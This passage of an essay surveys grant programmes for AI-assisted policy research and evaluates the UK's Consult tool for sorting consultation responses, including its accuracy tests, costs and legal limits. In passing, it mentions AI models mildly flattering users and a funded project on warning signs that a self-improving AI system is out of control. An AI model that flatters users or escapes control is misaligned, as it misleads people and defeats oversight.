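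Most of these organisations will have their own staff write reports or hold meetings, presumably with some help from the models. Coefficient Giving's payments for its grantees' ChatGPT subscriptions and credits belong in the same group.

Two larger OpenAI Foundation programmes don't fund governance research, though the second may improve government. In October, the foundation gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits, mainly local services, arts organisations and newsrooms. It also launched a $50 million scheme with the Rockefeller Foundation that month. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Rockefeller Foundation, OpenAI Foundation Announce $50 Million Partnership* describes grants of $500,000 to $2 million for organisations that help cities use AI in public services, such as flood alerts in Rio de Janeiro.

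### The few programmes in which AI does the research

Two of OpenAI's 14 policy grants pay for AI systems to do a substantial part of the analysis. Yonsei University in South Korea will test whether AI methods, checked by people, can assess how well the National Assembly oversees the government, including how often its members use evidence.

The other project, at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, simulates how households would respond to a policy such as a cash handout. According to *NTU team’s AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI* (Koh, 2026), the team receives $100,000, half of it in credits. It builds its simulated households from the anonymised records of more than a million users of a South Korean budgeting app. To protect users' privacy, at least three, five or ten people must share each profile, depending on how sensitive the data are.

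The team plans to check its predictions against what people spent before and after two South Korean handouts in July and September 2025. This is a much better test than asking whether the simulated answers look plausible. But the records run from 2023 to 2025, so the team has to withhold the data from the months after the handouts from the system, or the test will be too easy. The figure for extra spending used to judge the predictions will itself be an estimate. The team hopes the tool will work for any population by February 2027, which is ambitious because the system is built on data from users of one country's budgeting app.

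Coefficient Giving came closest to running a larger programme of this kind. Its call for proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning offered $8 million to $10 million in total, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Coefficient Giving wanted to fund AI forecasters, tools that break a vague question into ones that can be scored, and fact-checkers that trace a claim to its source. Most of the money would have gone to people building and testing these tools rather than to running them many times.

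In the call, Coefficient Giving responded to the objection that the market will supply such tools anyway. It expected AI companies to fix glaring errors such as invented papers, because customers notice them. It thought companies had less reason to fix subtler faults such as mild flattery, which might even please users. It also judged that the grants were too small and the projects too specialised for any general speed-up of AI to outweigh the benefits.

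Applications closed on 6 February 2026. On 25 February the foundation announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The call included a prediction that AI might match superforecasters before 2030, and by July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI probably already had. The closure therefore matters less for forecasting, which companies now sell, than for argument checkers and similar tools, which have fewer obvious buyers.

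In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation ran a 12-week fellowship for people building AI tools for reasoning and coordination. The fellowship, too, mainly paid for people's time.

Some AI labour is not part of any grant programme because staff use it in their ordinary work. Coefficient Giving reports that Damon Binder, a biosecurity researcher there, uses more tokens than any of his colleagues. He has many agents work together on detailed research reports for his team, which by his own estimate makes him five to ten times as fast. A foundation with such a researcher on its staff will learn more about what agents can do than one that only reads grant reports.

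| Programme | Sum | Date | Recipients | What it mainly buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, economic futures | $250 million | May 2026 | Outside organisations and its own team | People studying and responding to AI's effects |
| Anthropic, Economic Futures Research Fund | $200 million | July 2026 | Universities, institutes and nonprofits | People studying AI's effects |
| Coefficient Giving, health and wellbeing | $10–30 million | Applications until August 2026 | Research, policy and delivery projects | People studying and responding to AI's effects |
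| Humanity AI, open call | $10 million | September 2026 | American nonprofits | People responding to AI's effects |
| OpenAI, policy grants | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | August 2026 | 14 organisations | People, with access to models |
| NTU's share of those grants | $100,000, half in credits | August 2026 | One university team | AI doing the research |
| Coefficient Giving, forecasting and reasoning | $8–10 million planned, later reduced | Closed February 2026 | Nonprofits, companies and individuals | Building AI that does research |

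Coefficient Giving's call, even at its original size, would have equalled about 2% of the two largest funds combined. APE, which has produced more papers than any other project described here, is a university project outside these programmes.

### How the UK sorts consultation responses

The best-documented use of AI analysis inside a government is Consult, a tool for processing written responses to public consultations. The British government runs around 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials usually read a sample, agree on a list of themes, then read everything and record which themes each response mentions. According to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, departments often hire consultants to do this, for up to £100,000 per consultation.

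The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult to do most of the sorting. DSIT's *Consult*, the tool's entry in a public register from May 2025, describes a series of prompts to GPT-4o:

1. The model adds background to the consultation question, so that later prompts make sense on their own.
2. It classifies each response as for or against the proposal.
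3. It reads the responses in batches and suggests themes.
4. It merges duplicate themes and rewords them neutrally. "Freedom of choice", for example, can cover people on both sides of a debate about food advertising.
5. It assigns each response to as many themes as apply, and gives a reason.

Officials approve, edit or delete the suggested themes before the last step. They then use a dashboard to see how common each theme is and read the responses behind it.

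In 2025 the team tested Consult on a consultation about disability benefits. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people checked its work on 87,738 responses to 17 questions. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines two rates. Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found, and precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. The score is

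2 / (1/recall + 1/precision).

If a reviewer chose themes A and C and Consult chose only A, recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and the score is 0.67. The table compares results from several tests.

| Test | Consult against people | People against people |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, identical themes | 73% | 65% |
| Disability benefits, F1 score | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Campaign responses on the same subject, first phase, F1 score | 0.42 and 0.46 | 0.48 |
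| Water industry, F1 score | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Early test, agreement with a senior adviser's themes | 62% | 70–73% |

The comparison in the first two rows, where Consult seems to have beaten people, favours Consult. The reviewers saw the themes that Consult had already ticked and changed them if they disagreed, so doing nothing counted as agreement. If two reviewers each independently leave 73% of the responses alone and never make the same change to the rest, each will agree with Consult 73% of the time, but they will agree with each other only 53% of the time (0.73²). Two people who correct the same draft will tend to differ more from each other than from the draft, whether or not the draft is good.

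The early test in the last row avoided this problem by asking people to identify the themes themselves. Two policy advisers each labelled 600 responses, and a senior adviser's answers counted as correct. Consult did worse than both advisers. The test was small and took place in 2024, so a current model might do better, but a fair comparison would still need people who can't see Consult's answers.

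For most consultations, officials care more about which themes are common than about exact counts, and Consult ranked the themes well. The reviewers' corrections moved the 140 more common themes by an average of half a place in the rankings for their questions, and moved only four by more than two places. Accuracy was almost the same for people with and without a disability. Reviewers added about three times as many themes as they removed, so Consult misses themes more often than it wrongly assigns them.

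Ranking themes by how many people raise them can hide an important response, and accuracy scores don't measure this problem. One respondent who notices that a draft rule would accidentally ban a medical device may be more useful than 5,000 who object to the rule in general terms, yet a count of themes would list that response as a point raised by "very few".

### What the sorting cost and what it informed

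In 2025 Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost of £240, or half a penny each. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. At about £267 a day, the average staff cost used elsewhere in the government's announcement, the checking cost roughly £780. That is more than three times the cost of the computation, even in a case the government presents as a success for cheap automation.

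Those 22 hours come to 1.6 seconds per response. At 19 seconds each, the typical time in the disability test, the experts could have checked only about 4,200 responses, or 8% of the total. This may be enough to catch a badly worded theme, but the experts can't have read most of the responses.

The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* also reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Consult had two chances to match in the first comparison. Its average agreement with a single group must have been between about 61% and 69%, which is still above 55% but by a much smaller margin.

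The review led to the abolition of Ofwat, the water regulator, and the government says Consult helped to speed up that decision. The review team also read the responses from companies and other organisations by hand, and nobody has shown that the review's recommendations depended on the AI.

A later consultation shows more clearly why the time taken to analyse responses matters. From March to 26 May 2026, DSIT asked the public about children's use of social media, games and chatbots, and received 116,211 responses. The government announced its first decisions on 15 June, 20 days after the consultation closed. Teams of officials used to spend months analysing responses to this kind of consultation.

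According to DSIT's *Summary of evidence document* (2026), officials saved even more time by running Consult halfway through the consultation, on about 12,000 responses, and using the themes it found to analyse the full set. This could have missed views that appeared only in the second half, so officials checked that early and late responses were similar. They also read responses that contained a lot of evidence but matched no theme, and reviewed 279 emails one by one because many came from charities, companies and other organisations with specialist knowledge.

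This division of work is sensible, but a parent's answer to the questionnaire may not get the careful human reading that an organisation's email does. DSIT also warned that the respondents had chosen to take part and did not represent the public. It therefore commissioned a separate survey of a representative sample of parents and children, and reported the AI's counts in words such as "some" and "many" instead of exact percentages.

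It is hard to tell how much the AI analysis affected the decision. In *Growing up in the online world* (2026), DSIT emphasises that nine in ten parents supported a social media ban for under-16s. That figure appears to come from multiple-choice answers, which DSIT could have counted without AI. Ministers might also have settled on much of the plan before the consultation closed.

Consult's first live test was on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which the Scottish Government said would inform a bill. The Department for Transport has helped develop a second tool and assesses it in its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*. In all of these cases, AI sorted what people had said rather than estimating what a policy would do. A pipeline like APE offers such estimates, which a minister would have much more reason to question.

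### Obstacles inside government

Consult avoided the common obstacle of procurement because the government built it. DSIT's register lists no outside supplier for the tool, and departments use it for free. A department that buys AI labour from a company usually has to write a specification and, above a certain value, invite competing bids. The leading models change every few months, so the specification can be out of date by the time the contract starts. Specifications are also hard to write for research whose quality nobody can measure well.

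Existing contracts can determine which model officials use, without a competition. The same team also built Redbox, an assistant that at its peak helped 5,330 officials summarise documents and draft briefings. The team has stopped developing it, partly because departments now get products such as Microsoft Copilot through their existing software deals. This saves effort, but officials may use whichever model comes with their email instead of the one that does best on their work.

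Protecting confidential material causes further delay. Consult runs on the government's own cloud accounts, staff with security clearance maintain it, and only government computers can reach it. According to DSIT, neither Microsoft nor OpenAI can see the responses or train models on them. Each department must still assess the risks to personal data before it uses the tool. Public consultation responses are fairly easy to handle because respondents expect officials to read them. A programme that gave agents intelligence reports or a country's negotiating position would need much tighter protection, and perhaps an open-weight model running on the government's own chips.

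Whether an AI system can read consultation responses on a minister's behalf is also a legal question. Since *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), English courts have required public bodies to take these responses conscientiously into account. DSIT acknowledged legal concerns about how to use AI while making sure that officials properly read and consider every response. A judge might accept a theme count with sample checks for 33,000 copies of the same campaign email, but not for a long submission from a person whose benefits the policy would cut.

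Officials remain formally responsible for mistakes. DSIT says Consult needs no appeals process because it makes no decisions, and that civil servants must check its output before using it in a report. But an official who has 1.6 seconds per response can't properly inspect the work she is responsible for. The arrangement is fairer if the department first sets an acceptable error rate and gives her time to measure it, so that she isn't blamed for somebody else's staffing decision.

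People also have to negotiate and ratify treaties themselves, as Cotra said, and a legislator who has argued over a compromise is more likely to defend it than one who received it in a report. Several of OpenAI's grants pay for people to meet. They support the joint commission on AI and work and the Windfall Trust, which is bringing together economists, policy experts and pollsters in working groups in five regions. With more compute, these groups would have better papers to discuss, but they would not agree any sooner.

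These obstacles support Cotra's warning to 80,000 Hours that regulators may adopt AI more slowly than the companies they regulate. Consult's history fits this warning. Its team finished first comparing the tool with human coders in November 2024. In September 2026 the team was still testing it on a small number of consultations and accepting no new ones, with a wider release planned for 2027. An AI company can give its lawyers a new model on the day it finishes testing. If the company then sends a regulator a 5,000-page safety case, the regulator may have to read it with an older model or without AI.

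Some of the delay is useful because the published evaluations let outsiders find weaknesses in the tests. Australia's experience with Deloitte shows the risk of AI-assisted work reaching a department without such checks. A regulator could keep the evaluations and still save time by preparing one standard test, getting security approval for several suppliers at once, and rerunning the test whenever a new model appears.

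### When AI companies pay for research on AI

The two largest funds come from an AI company and a foundation that controls one and owns a large stake in it. Their grantees will study who loses jobs because of AI, who should pay for those losses and how governments should respond. The answers could cost the sponsors a lot of money.

Both companies also try to influence policy directly. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, from April 2026, set out the company's proposals and offered grants for work that "builds on these and related policy ideas". Anthropic's fund starts from the company's published policy framework, and the company has given $40 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation.

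The companies offer some safeguards. OpenAI says it wants independent organisations to challenge its assumptions, and Semafor notes that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum. Some of the projects could produce results that the companies don't welcome. The Tax Foundation will examine how to tax an economy that relies more on AI, and the Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs that a self-improving AI system is out of control. Anthropic's list of research topics includes taxes on compute and tokens, which the company would have to pay.

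These safeguards protect a project's findings from the sponsor's influence better than they protect the choice of research questions. Two of OpenAI's 14 projects study a "Right to AI", which would presumably increase demand for OpenAI's products, and a third looks at how American states can supply more electricity to data centres. Each may be excellent research, but a sponsor that chooses 14 projects from more than 400 proposals can influence the debate through that choice, without changing any report. Abdalla and Abdalla made a similar argument in their study of university funding.

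Applicants for OpenAI's *Teen development research grants* must be able to produce trustworthy findings whether or not these favour AI companies. But OpenAI also judges how well a project complements its own research agenda, and may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT. A researcher who wanted to study whether teenagers do better without any chatbot would meet the first criterion more easily than the other two.

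A think tank with a six-month grant will soon want another, so it also has a reason not to annoy the sponsor, even if nobody asks it to change a sentence. A company could reduce this pressure by paying for several years in advance, letting an outside panel choose the questions and recipients, and giving up any right to see results before publication. It could also make unrestricted grants, as the OpenAI Foundation did for the 163 nonprofits. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says those grantees may use any AI product or none.

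Refusing company money would not fully solve the problem, since much of the philanthropic money for AI research also comes from people who own shares in AI companies. Governments could pay for more of the work, though they too have reasons to prefer some findings.

Credits probably cost the company less than their face value. They also create a conflict of interest that cash does not, because they work only on the company's own models. If agents running on a company's model analyse a tax on that company, a bias in the model could affect the result even if the researchers are independent. Humanity AI reduces this risk by giving priority to projects that use open-weight models. Other funders could ask grantees to repeat sensitive analyses on a rival company's model, which would add tens of dollars, or perhaps a few hundred, to the cost of a paper at the prices given earlier.
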